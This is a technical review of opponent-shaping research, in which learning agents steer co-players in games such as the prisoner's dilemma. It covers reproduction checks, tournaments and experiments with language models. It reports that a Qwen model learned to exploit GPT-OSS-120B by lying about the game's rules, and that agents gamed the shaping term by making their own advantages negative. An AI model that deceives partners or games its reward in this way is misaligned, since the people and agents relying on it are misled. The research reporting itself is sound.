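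Foerster and colleagues also matched different learners against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. Two naive learners scored −1.99 each in this test, and two LOLA agents −1.04. A player therefore does better with LOLA whichever of the two rules the other player uses. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than LOLA's −1.04. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit, but noted that they had only tried gradient-based opponents.

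LOLA faced four older learning algorithms in a round-robin tournament, with each pair playing 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

The coin game was a harder test because the agents needed recurrent neural networks and had to estimate gradients from play. Over 10 runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to infer each other's parameters, not far above the 50 per cent expected from ignoring colour. These self-play results do not show whether the agents were reciprocating or cooperating unconditionally.

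Zhao and colleagues later pointed out a bug in the original coin game. When both players reached a coin together, the program always gave it to the red player. Because of this bug, they consider the published coin-game results irreproducible.

LOLA's result in the prisoner's dilemma has much better support. Lu and colleagues got a score of −1.09 for a pair of LOLA agents with exact gradients, and Lee and colleagues got −1.04. Foerster co-authored the first study but had no part in the second.

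### POLA compared with LOLA

Zhao and colleagues tested LOLA and outer POLA in the two-player contribution game, with 20 runs for each setting. They varied f, the factor by which the common pool grows, and encoded the policies as ordinary tables, neural networks or transformed tables. They counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if it met two conditions:

- the agents earned more than 80 per cent of the reward for full cooperation
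- both agents cooperated with a probability below 0.65 after the other had defected.

LOLA with ordinary tables met this criterion in every run at every tested value of f above 1. It failed with neural networks at low values of f, and with transformed tables at all values. Outer POLA succeeded with tables and neural networks, and mostly succeeded with transformed tables. Neither method learned to cooperate when f was below 1, where cooperation benefits nobody.

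The second condition is lenient. At f = 1.33, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating pays only if it makes the other player at least 52 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. An agent that always cooperates after cooperation and 60 per cent of the time after defection would meet the criterion, although its co-player would gain by defecting. Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also publish the average probabilities that the agents learned. For outer POLA with neural networks, these were:

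| | f = 1.1 | f = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| After both cooperated | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| After only the other cooperated | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| After only the agent cooperated | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| After both defected | 0.00 | 0.02 |

These agents forgive about half of all first defections, whereas tit-for-tat forgives none. If a co-player defects once against an agent with these average probabilities and then returns to cooperation, its later losses at f = 1.33 are about 1.2 times what it gained by defecting, so it ends up worse off. At f = 1.1, the losses are only about 0.6 times the gain, so it benefits from an occasional defection. POLA agents had therefore learned to cooperate with each other at f = 1.1, but not to fully deter a co-player looking for small gains.

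In the next experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents recurrent networks, which let them remember all earlier rounds. They set f to 1.33 and did 10 training runs with different random seeds. POLA agents cooperated with each other almost all the time. LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to defect, and seven other learning rates for the simulated co-player gave similar or worse results.

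The researchers then matched the trained agents against a program that always defects. The best possible score against it is 0, while an agent that always cooperates gets −1/3 per round. POLA agents scored close to 0. An agent that always defects would also score 0, so this result shows reciprocity only when combined with the high score that POLA agents got when playing each other. Agents that had to learn a model of the co-player from its moves behaved similarly.

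The pattern was the same in the coin game. POLA agents came close to the maximum of 1/3 point per step with each other, and scored near the optimum of 0 against a program that always takes the shortest path to the coin. POLA agents that modelled their co-player cooperated slightly less. LOLA agents soon learned to defect, and their later training was unstable.

LOLA's failure here does not directly contradict the 80 per cent in the original paper, because Zhao and colleagues made several changes that could have affected the result. They fixed the tie rule, used the DiCE version of LOLA, shortened the episodes and gave the agents larger networks of a different type. But Lu and colleagues cite another study in which the DiCE version also achieved little, in a simplified coin game where the players shared a goal.

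### Cooperation or exploitation

M-FOS and SHAPER can plan over many of a co-player's learning steps, and they used this to exploit naive learners. In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2 per round. M-FOS played much like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner adjusted its policy by one gradient step at a time, which was too slow to adapt to these changes.

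The co-player's slow learning only partly explained M-FOS's success. Lu and colleagues also tried a co-player that was given M-FOS's next policy before each episode and calculated the best reply to it. M-FOS still scored −0.71 by settling on a policy close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, but only with one of its two training methods. M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA −2.09 when M-FOS was trained with a genetic algorithm. With PPO, they scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost mutual cooperation. The paper's main results use whichever method did better against each opponent. The earlier finding that second-order LOLA could not exploit LOLA therefore reflected the kind of opponent tested, as Foerster and colleagues had suspected.

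Two M-FOS agents scored −1.01 each after training gradually replaced their naive co-players with M-FOS agents. LOLA was less reliable in self-play outside the prisoner's dilemma. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who drives straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA agents learned to drive straight, which earned them 0.94 per round against naive learners. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each, so they must have crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds.

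In the prisoner's dilemma with episodes of fixed length, Khan and colleagues report that SHAPER scored −0.1 and its naive co-player −2.8, close to the 0 and −3 that result when one player always defects and the other always cooperates. The scores add up to −2.9, compared with −4 for mutual defection, so global welfare was higher than under mutual defection even though the naive co-player did worse.

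SHAPER had a very different effect in a larger game based on the same dilemma. Two agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one fires a beam at the other, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The mix of tokens each player holds determines its chance of cooperating. SHAPER earned 22.4 points per episode and its naive co-player 21.5, while two naive learners earned 5.6 each. SHAPER achieved this partly by picking up most of the tokens early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left its co-player with mainly "cooperate" tokens. The co-player then learned that using them brought reward. This method depends on controlling what the co-player can collect and has no counterpart in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

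Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER only against naive learners, then had two copies play each other in the grid game. Each copy earned 16.5 points, less than SHAPER earned against a naive learner but about three times what naive learners earned against each other. When SHAPER played M-FOS, SHAPER earned only 7.3 points and M-FOS only 5.1.

The papers on later methods report more cooperation in self-play. The LOQA and Advantage Alignment papers report that their agents learned policies resembling tit-for-tat. Results for the other three methods are more mixed. The Reciprocator alternated between cooperating with a naive learner and exploiting it, while COALA-PG and the agents trained for in-context inference learned extortion or cooperation depending on their training partners.

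### A learned update rule

Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). They trained a small neural network to act as the update rule instead of deriving one by hand. After each match of 20 rounds, the network takes as input the agent's own record of the match, which includes how often the co-player cooperated in each situation and what the agent earned. It then outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The network has no access to the co-player's policy, rewards or learning rule.

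During training, a new agent with a random policy learned under this rule for 100 matches, and the researchers adjusted the rule to increase the agent's total return. At first, among the co-players, copies of the agent had a weight of 40 per cent, naive learners had another 40 per cent, and the rest went to programs that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In six further rounds, the researchers added opponents trained to exploit the rule. They then froze the rule for testing.

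In the prisoner's dilemma used by Lee and colleagues, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. By the 50th match against a naive learner, the learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16 per cent, so the DUOS agent earned 4.4 points per round.

A control experiment showed that the changes in the agent's policy had produced this result. When the agent's final policy was fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds and the agent earned 1.4. The agent had to get the learner to cooperate before it could exploit it.

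Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds overall and in almost all rounds by the end. Agents from separately trained rules also came to cooperate with each other. These results are weaker evidence of cooperation between self-interested agents than they seem, because the researchers trained the rule in self-play on the average of both players' returns. Since both players use the same rule in a symmetric game, maximising this average also maximises each player's expected return. But this training gives neither copy an incentive to gain at the other's expense, whereas two agents trained separately on their own returns would have one.

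### Which published results the checks reproduced

Before the tournaments, Lee and colleagues compared their version of each earlier method with its original paper. They wrote down the checks and pass rules in advance, apart from one follow-up test of COALA-PG. Two of the checks had no numerical bar. These are the results for the prisoner's dilemma:

| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
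| LOLA, exact gradients | No bar; the paper reports −1.06, and −1.98 for naive learners | −1.04 and −1.98: matched |
| Outer POLA | No bar; comparison with the original code and published results | Within 10⁻⁹ of the code: matched |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | Within 0.1 of −0.51, and within 0.2 of −2.14 for the learner | About −0.48 and −2.18 in two seeds: passed |
| SHAPER | At least 3.15 points per round | Average of 2.97, with one of three seeds above the bar: failed |
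| Reciprocator, formula in the paper | Successful shaping in at least 5 of 8 seeds | 0 of 8: failed |
| Reciprocator, released code | The same | 8 of 8: passed |
| COALA-PG against naive learners | Return of at least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40: passed |
| COALA-PG in a mixed group | Recovery score of at least 0.5 | 0.035: failed |
| LOQA | Published policy in at least 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with those in the code: failed |
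| Advantage Alignment | Cooperation probabilities close to the published policy | 0 of 3 with LOLA's payoffs, 0 of 3 with 1.5 added to each payoff: failed |

The successful attempts to reproduce LOLA and POLA cover only the versions with exact gradients. They don't show whether results from the versions that learn from play, including those used in the original coin game experiments, can be reproduced.

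SHAPER's narrow failure does not contradict any score in the original paper, because the check tested whether SHAPER could adapt to a new format. Khan and colleagues had used 100 episodes of 100 rounds, while the tournaments used 50 matches of 20 rounds. A SHAPER agent trained in the longer format earned 3.63 points in that format but only 2.67 in the shorter one. To pass the check set by Lee and colleagues, SHAPER had to recover at least half of this loss when trained in the shorter format.

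The Reciprocator's result is the clearest. An agent built from the formula in the paper never passed, while one built from the released code always did, so the written description seems to omit or misstate something important. M-FOS had a similar but smaller problem in matching pennies, where the published score is 0.20. It scored 0.134 with the learning rate printed in the paper and 0.194 with the rate in the paper's script, which is ten times as high.

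Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct COALA-PG because its code has not been released. Their version learned to shape naive learners even faster than the original, but it did not reproduce the result for training in a mixed group, where the original agents came to cooperate with each other. Their work therefore independently supports the finding about exploitation but not the one about cooperation. They did not check the separate experiment in which Meulemans and colleagues used exact gradients.

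### What a failed check shows

A failed reproduction means that another research group could not get the published result from the paper and code with the settings it tried. The original result may depend on luck or on settings the paper does not mention, or the reproduction may contain a mistake.

Three seeds can only roughly separate these possibilities. If a method must succeed in at least two of three runs, one that works half the time would fail this requirement half the time, and one that works 90 per cent of the time would fail it about 3 per cent of the time. LOQA succeeded once with the paper's settings, which suggests that it can learn the published policy but does not do so reliably in this implementation.

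None of the six Advantage Alignment runs succeeded, but this result is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues had to fill in more missing details. The Advantage Alignment paper does not state its prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the released code is for other environments. When a direct adaptation of that code failed, they rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, which had not passed reliably. A fault in LOQA's code could therefore have affected both methods. They tested the two methods only in the prisoner's dilemma, so the published coin-game results remain unchecked.

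The tournaments left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment, two of the methods reported to learn reciprocity, so the results don't show how DUOS would perform against either.

### The tournaments

Each pair of methods played 50 matches of 20 rounds, repeated 128 times for every combination of trained agents. A method's score was its average reward against all the others, with self-play counted separately. The LOLA and POLA agents had to infer the co-player's policy from its moves. The table shows the results for the prisoner's dilemma, without a second version of M-FOS.

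| Method | Average against other methods | Own score against a naive learner | Naive learner's score | Self-play (0 = worst entrant, 1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 | 0.62 |
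| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – | 0.03 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 0.09 |

Of the methods paired with the naive learner, LOLA came closest to mutual cooperation. DUOS, M-FOS and POLA exploited the naive learner heavily, but the naive learner earned more than the Reciprocator. DUOS earned the most on average, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments in a similar way, earning well with many partners without outscoring any of them.

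Different shapers rarely cooperated with each other. In every pairing among LOLA, POLA, M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG, both players averaged less than 2 points, where mutual defection gives 1 and mutual cooperation gives 3. These averages include the early matches, when some agents were still learning. DUOS and LOLA had the highest scores of any mixed pair, averaging 2.58 and 2.76.

POLA's low self-play score contrasts with the near-complete cooperation that Zhao and colleagues found. But the tournament version, unlike the one that had passed the check, fitted its model of the co-player to 20 rounds of play at a time and had only 50 matches to learn. Lee and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

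M-FOS's low score is easier to explain because the tournament version had trained only against naive learners. A version that also trained against other M-FOS agents scored 1.03 on the same scale, slightly above DUOS.

DUOS also ranked first on average across five games, scoring 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by SHAPER (0.71), M-FOS (0.61) and naive learning (0.39). Only these four methods played all five games. DUOS came second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the coin game, and fifth in Stag Hunt. It had ranked first in Chicken until the researchers added SHAPER, which did not swerve. DUOS did not swerve against SHAPER either. The ranking therefore depends on which opponents take part, and DUOS had an advantage because it trained against copies of itself and against exploiters.

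DUOS did not learn to shape its co-players in the coin game. Its rule there could only shrink or reverse an ordinary policy gradient step, and after training the rule left the step almost unchanged. DUOS still had the best self-play score of the five entrants, about 0.01 points per step. Players who take every coin they can reach average about 0, so none of the entrants learned to cooperate with a copy of itself in the 16 episodes available.

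### Problems with the coin game

Khan and colleagues identified two faults in the coin game as a test of opponent shaping. A shaper that has trained for a long time moves towards coins much faster than a new learner and can collect nearly all of them before the learner reaches any. The learner then gets too little reward to learn from, and the shaper scores well without having taught it anything.

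To avoid this, Khan and colleagues changed what the agents see so that each always appears at the centre of its own view. New learners could then learn even against experienced players. They recommend checking this in any such experiment by having new learners play against already-trained naive learners.

The second fault is that the current position often shows what the players have just done. If both players and a coin are on the same square, for example, they almost certainly went for the same coin, so one of them was taking the other's colour. An agent can therefore respond to a defection without remembering it. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd, a shaping method whose agent has no memory, scored 5.4 points per episode against a naive learner, compared with SHAPER's 4.6. In matching pennies, where memory is necessary, the same method gained nothing. A good coin-game score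 is thus weak evidence that an agent can track its co-player's behaviour over time.

Comparing coin-game scores between papers is also difficult. The payoffs are the same in the studies by Foerster, Zhao, Lu, Khan, Lee and their colleagues, but the rules and units differ:

| Study | Coins | Unit of the main score |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | One at a time, in a random colour | Points per episode |
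| Zhao and colleagues | One at a time, in alternating colours | Points per step |
| Khan and colleagues | One of each colour | Points per episode |
| Lee and colleagues | One of each colour | Points per step |

Results for M-FOS against a naive learner differ greatly between studies. In the original paper, M-FOS scored 44.3, which according to Lee and colleagues is a total over 240 steps, and the learner scored −24.6. In Lee and colleagues' own tournament, M-FOS scored 0.41 per step and the learner −0.45. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, M-FOS trained with evolution strategies scored 3.1 per episode and the learner 2.3. The different units do not explain the disagreement, since M-FOS exploited the learner in the first two studies and benefited it in the third.

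Lee and colleagues also had trouble reproducing cooperation between M-FOS agents in the coin game. Only one of three seeds reached their threshold of three-quarters of the published score. Their coin-game check of the Reciprocator was uninformative, because a pair of naive learners also passed it in one of two control runs.

### From pairs to groups

Some strategies differ only when there are more than two players. An agent could cooperate if at least one other player did, if most did or if all did. With a single co-player, these three rules are identical, so a two-player experiment cannot show which one an agent has learned. All three would pass Zhao and colleagues' test against a constant defector. In a group of five with one free rider, however, the first two rules would keep cooperating and the third would stop.

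Two-player games also let an agent treat each co-player separately. DUOS exploits a naive learner in one game and cooperates with a copy of itself in another. If the DUOS agent, its copy and the naive learner all played the same contribution game, the agent could not exploit the learner without also hurting its copy. Neither two-player score predicts how these agents would learn to behave in the three-player game.

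## Experiments with language models

The agents described so far were small networks or tables that mostly started from nearly random behaviour. A large language model has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so it starts with habits that may include cooperating. The older methods are also hard to apply to language models, because LOLA's second derivatives are impractical with billions of parameters and most language models lack the recurrent hidden state that SHAPER uses as its memory. In late 2025, two research groups adapted other shaping methods to language models. One studied whether a model can steer a co-player that keeps learning, and the other tried to train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit.

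### How ShapeLLM works

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which treats the co-player's learning as a meta-game, as M-FOS and SHAPER do. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. In each round, a player reads the payoffs and the previous round's moves, then answers with a single letter, such as C or D. Any other answer incurs a penalty.

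ShapeLLM puts the shaper's memory into the prompt, which lists the last moves and how often each of the four outcomes has occurred since the trial began. A trial is a meta-episode like SHAPER's and consists of five episodes. In each episode, the two models play five games of 20 rounds in parallel, and the co-player then updates its weights with PPO to increase its return per episode. The shaper updates its weights with PPO only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward.

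"Weights" here means a small set of added parameters called a LoRA adapter, because training leaves each player's original model unchanged. Garcia Segura and colleagues do not describe resetting the co-player between trials, so it learns alongside the shaper throughout training. After training, each pair played 100 test games.

### Steering a learning co-player

The table gives average rewards per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

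| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the co-player could have guaranteed itself 1 point per round by always defecting. If it had earned at least that much, the shaper could have earned at most 3.67 points per round. The shaper earned 3.96 because the co-player learned a policy far from its best reply. If the co-player always cooperated, the shaper cooperated in about 3 per cent of rounds, given these scores. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the co-player kept cooperating,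 and finally lowered it further.

The co-player did not correct its mistake, possibly because a learner that almost always cooperates seldom tries defecting and so has little evidence that defecting brings a higher reward. The results do not show whether it would recover with more training.

The co-player in matching pennies made a similar mistake. It could have broken even by choosing at random, but it lost almost every round. The shaper's two winning outcomes, two heads and two tails, came up equally often, so the co-player was playing both heads and tails, but in a pattern the shaper could predict.

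In chicken, swerving is the best reply to an opponent who drives straight, so the shaper's co-player was not making a mistake when it swerved and scored low. Naive pairs also settled with one player swerving and the other driving straight, but which player swerved varied between runs. With a shaper, it was reliably the co-player that swerved.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the co-player's starting policy. A language model's first choices depend on the letters that stand for the actions. The model cooperated in the first round 68 per cent of the time when N meant cooperate and Y meant defect, but only 12 per cent of the time with I and X. The researchers searched 325 pairs of letters for those that brought the rate of first-round cooperation closest to three target probabilities, then trained a new shaper against each co-player. Each table cell gives the shaper's reward first.

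| Co-player's initial chance of cooperating, playing heads or swerving | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 0.96, −0.96 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| About 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| About 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 0.99, −0.99 | 2.95, 1.05 |

The starting policy made little difference to the final scores, which shows that the training procedure works against several starting policies. But every co-player was the same model with the same learning method, and shapers faced only co-players they had trained with. The results therefore don't show whether a trained shaper could steer an unfamiliar learner, which M-FOS agents have to do each time their co-player resets.

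### When shaping leads to coordination

In the stag hunt, players who both hunt stag get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 or 1, depending on what the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on hare, whereas every pair with a shaper settled on stag. Both players prefer this outcome, so the shaper only had to lead its co-player to it.

The modified prisoner's dilemma was a harder test. The researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 but left the co-player's payoffs unchanged. Mutual cooperation was then the shaper's best outcome, but its co-player could still gain a point by defecting against a cooperator. All runs ended in mutual cooperation, which suggests that the shaper had made defection unprofitable over the longer term.

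Without the bonus, the same method led to exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating is then the shaper's best move whatever the co-player does, so the co-player does best by defecting. None of their experiments matched two shapers against each other, so the results don't show whether shapers built from language models would learn to reciprocate.

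### Was it the shaping?

The shaper saw more than its co-player did, and this alone might have given it an advantage. As a control, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners the counts of outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the scores stayed about the same as for two ordinary naive learners. In chicken, the better-informed player got its preferred outcome in 80 per cent of runs, but in none after the researchers changed the letters for its opponent's actions, so its apparent advantage came from the starting policies.

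The comparison with this control doesn't separate the benefit of remembering earlier episodes from the effect of changing more slowly than the co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the co-player's, and the shaper updated once for every five of the co-player's updates. In the control, the two players had the same learning rate and updated equally often.

The games also used little of what a language model can do. The co-player saw only the previous round's moves, so apart from illegal answers it had a memory-one policy, as in the original LOLA experiments. Pre-training mainly affected the starting values of its five probabilities of cooperating. When the researchers listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating about 99 per cent of the time, and some runs stayed at mutual cooperation until the researchers added a reward for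 trying both actions.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models keep cooperating after ordinary reinforcement learning. They used a multi-agent version of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to increase their own rewards in self-play. GRPO evaluates each attempt by comparing its reward with the average of similar attempts.

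The researchers used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the actions were called A and B and the prompt did not name the game, so that models could not simply recall advice about it.
- In Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls. Both know how much each item is worth to each player, and both submit their claims at the same time.
- In Trust-and-Split, players divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.

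If the claims in Trust-and-Split add up to more than ten coins, each player gets a share in proportion to their claim. When the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Both win equally often, so each averages 50 per round. If both always claim all the coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. A player with the losing hand can therefore gain 5 points by claiming everything, but the other player then loses 50.

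Ordinary training, in which each model learned from its own rewards, led to greedy play in all three games and all the model families, despite the models' cooperative habits from pre-training. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's scores started above the level of mutual defection and then drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

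### Adapting Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment changes only the advantages in an ordinary policy gradient, so it suits large models better than LOLA does. One of the two main changes Piche and colleagues made for language models was a new way to estimate advantages, because separate networks that predict returns are often unreliable in this setting. They run several complete games with the same random draws, such as the same hands, and subtract the average return of the other games from each game's return. The difference mostly reflects the players' choices.

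The second change was to keep earlier versions of the agent as opponents. Half of the training games are against an older version and the rest are against the current one. The older versions take little space to store because each is only a LoRA adapter. Every token in a turn receives the same modified advantage.

The weight of the shaping term, β, needed tuning. Agents became greedy when β was too small, and when it was too large they learned to increase the shaping term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The experiments used values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three games.

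### Cooperation and resistance to exploitation

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a program that always cooperates, and they defected against one that always defects. Their scores in the other two games were:

| Pair (first player's score, then second player's) | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
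|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Unconditional cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and an unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Against greedy agents, the trained agents did only slightly worse than if they had played greedily, while unconditional cooperators did much worse. In one sample game of Trust-and-Split, an agent claimed too much and its partner retaliated, then cooperated again once the first agent did. The trained agents also exploited unconditional cooperators to some extent, so they were not simply reciprocating. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

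The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. Two runs also failed in Split No-Comm. With the same prompt and settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, broke down and produced malformed text.

The cooperation depended on the shaping term. In a control experiment with three runs per game, removing only that term made all runs greedy, and the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. The other components mattered in particular games. Removing the older opponents led to greedy play in Split No-Comm, and removing the new advantage estimate stopped progress in Trust-and-Split.

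These results support Advantage Alignment more strongly than might be expected after Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce it in the prisoner's dilemma. The code is public, but the results are not an independent replication, because Duque and Aghajohari, who developed the method, are among the co-authors. In the self-play tests, each agent met only copies of itself, so it is unclear whether agents from separate training runs would cooperate with one another.

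### Learners trained against fixed models

A stricter test of an agent is to train a new learner specifically to beat it. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by lying about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents ran with low reasoning effort and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the same trick may not work on those.

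Learners trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate. This extends Lerer and Peysakhovich's coin-game result to negotiation in natural language. The fixed agents had learned to retaliate rather than following a hand-written rule.

### Beyond two players

Both studies show that large pretrained models can influence what other players learn by using only moves and messages. Neither kind of shaper needs access to the co-player's weights or rewards during play, although Advantage Alignment needs the co-player's rewards during training.

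A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, but Garcia Segura and colleagues argue that shaping becomes a risk if models later train on data from their interactions. But in their experiments, the co-player learned only from games against the shaper. A model with many partners would learn from all of them, so a shaper that supplied 1 per cent of the training data would have roughly a hundredth of the influence on each update that it would have as the only partner.

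All of these games had two players. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have three or more language models learning by opponent shaping. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) is the closest work. It trained seven models together, each with its own LoRA adapter. In one of its games, Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, but apples grow only if some agents clean a river. With Qwen3-4B, the group went from eating no apples to eating an average of 93 per episode, and some agents specialised in cleaning.

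Every agent in that study received the whole team's reward, so none had a reason to free ride. The study therefore provides little evidence about cooperation between self-interested agents, but it shows that seven small language models can be trained at once on a single graphics processor. Mao and Perrault also warn against judging cooperation by reward. In a two-player cooking game, a team scored well although one agent did all the work.

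Limited computing power is one obstacle to testing Advantage Alignment in a group of language models, and the difficulty of punishing only the greedy player is another. If three players divided the coins in Trust-and-Split, a player who claimed more to retaliate against a greedy one would also hurt the third player, who had not been greedy, just as withholding does in the contribution game. The third player might then retaliate as well.

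## Theory of reciprocity in groups

In a two-player game, one agent that reciprocates can make cooperation profitable for its co-player, but in a larger group a single reciprocator is often not enough. Each contribution may be worth less to the players who receive it, the reciprocator has to respond to several players with one action, and withholding a contribution also hurts players who cooperated.

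### How much reciprocity a contributor needs

The following calculation uses only the payoffs of the contribution game and does not come from a published source. In a group of N, player j pays 1 to contribute and gets f/N back, so contributing costs it 1 − f/N in the current round. Suppose the contribution also makes the others more likely to contribute in the next round, and write S for the total rise in their probabilities. If two co-players each become 30 percentage points more likely to contribute, for instance, S is 0.6. Each extra contribution is worth f/N to player j, so the next round brings it γSf/N. Contributing pays if this covers the cost, that is, if

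S ≥ (N − f)/(γf)

The table uses γ = 0.96 and f = 4/3, the value that gives the standard prisoner's dilemma when N = 2.

| Players | Required S | Average rise per co-player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 6.77 | 0.75 |

A perfect reciprocator, who contributes if player j did and withholds otherwise, adds 1 to S. One is enough in a two-player game, but a group of three needs two, a group of five needs three, and a group of ten needs seven.

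The required response grows because f stays the same while more players share each contribution. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* gives this fall in individual gain as the classical reason to expect large groups to fail, but adds that other researchers dispute that the gain must fall. If f rises in proportion to N, so that f/N stays at 2/3, the required S is 0.52 at any group size.

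Even then, one reciprocator may not be enough. Suppose it contributes with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the last round. Each co-player's contribution then raises that probability by only 1/(N − 1), because the reciprocator has a single action with which to respond to everyone. The increase is 0.50 in a group of three, just short of the required 0.52, and 0.11 in a group of ten.

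Withholding also punishes contributors along with free riders. With one free rider in a group of ten, eight-ninths of the harm to co-players falls on those who contributed.

Powers and Lehmann (2016) reach similar conclusions in *When is bigger better?*, a review of how helping evolves in animals and humans. They argue that in a repeated public goods game, the response to any one member's behaviour falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the group size, because players can react only to what the group did as a whole. Limited memory weakens the response further. In one experiment they cite, people who had to remember whether each of 15 group members had cooperated on their last move were wrong 24 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had remembered half the moves and guessed the rest.

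Powers and Lehmann also question the assumption that each contribution adds the same amount to the pool. In nature, extra help usually adds less and less once a group is large. But some tasks need a minimum number of helpers. Bark beetles, for example, must attack a tree together to overcome its defences. For such tasks, one more helper is most valuable in a group of intermediate size.

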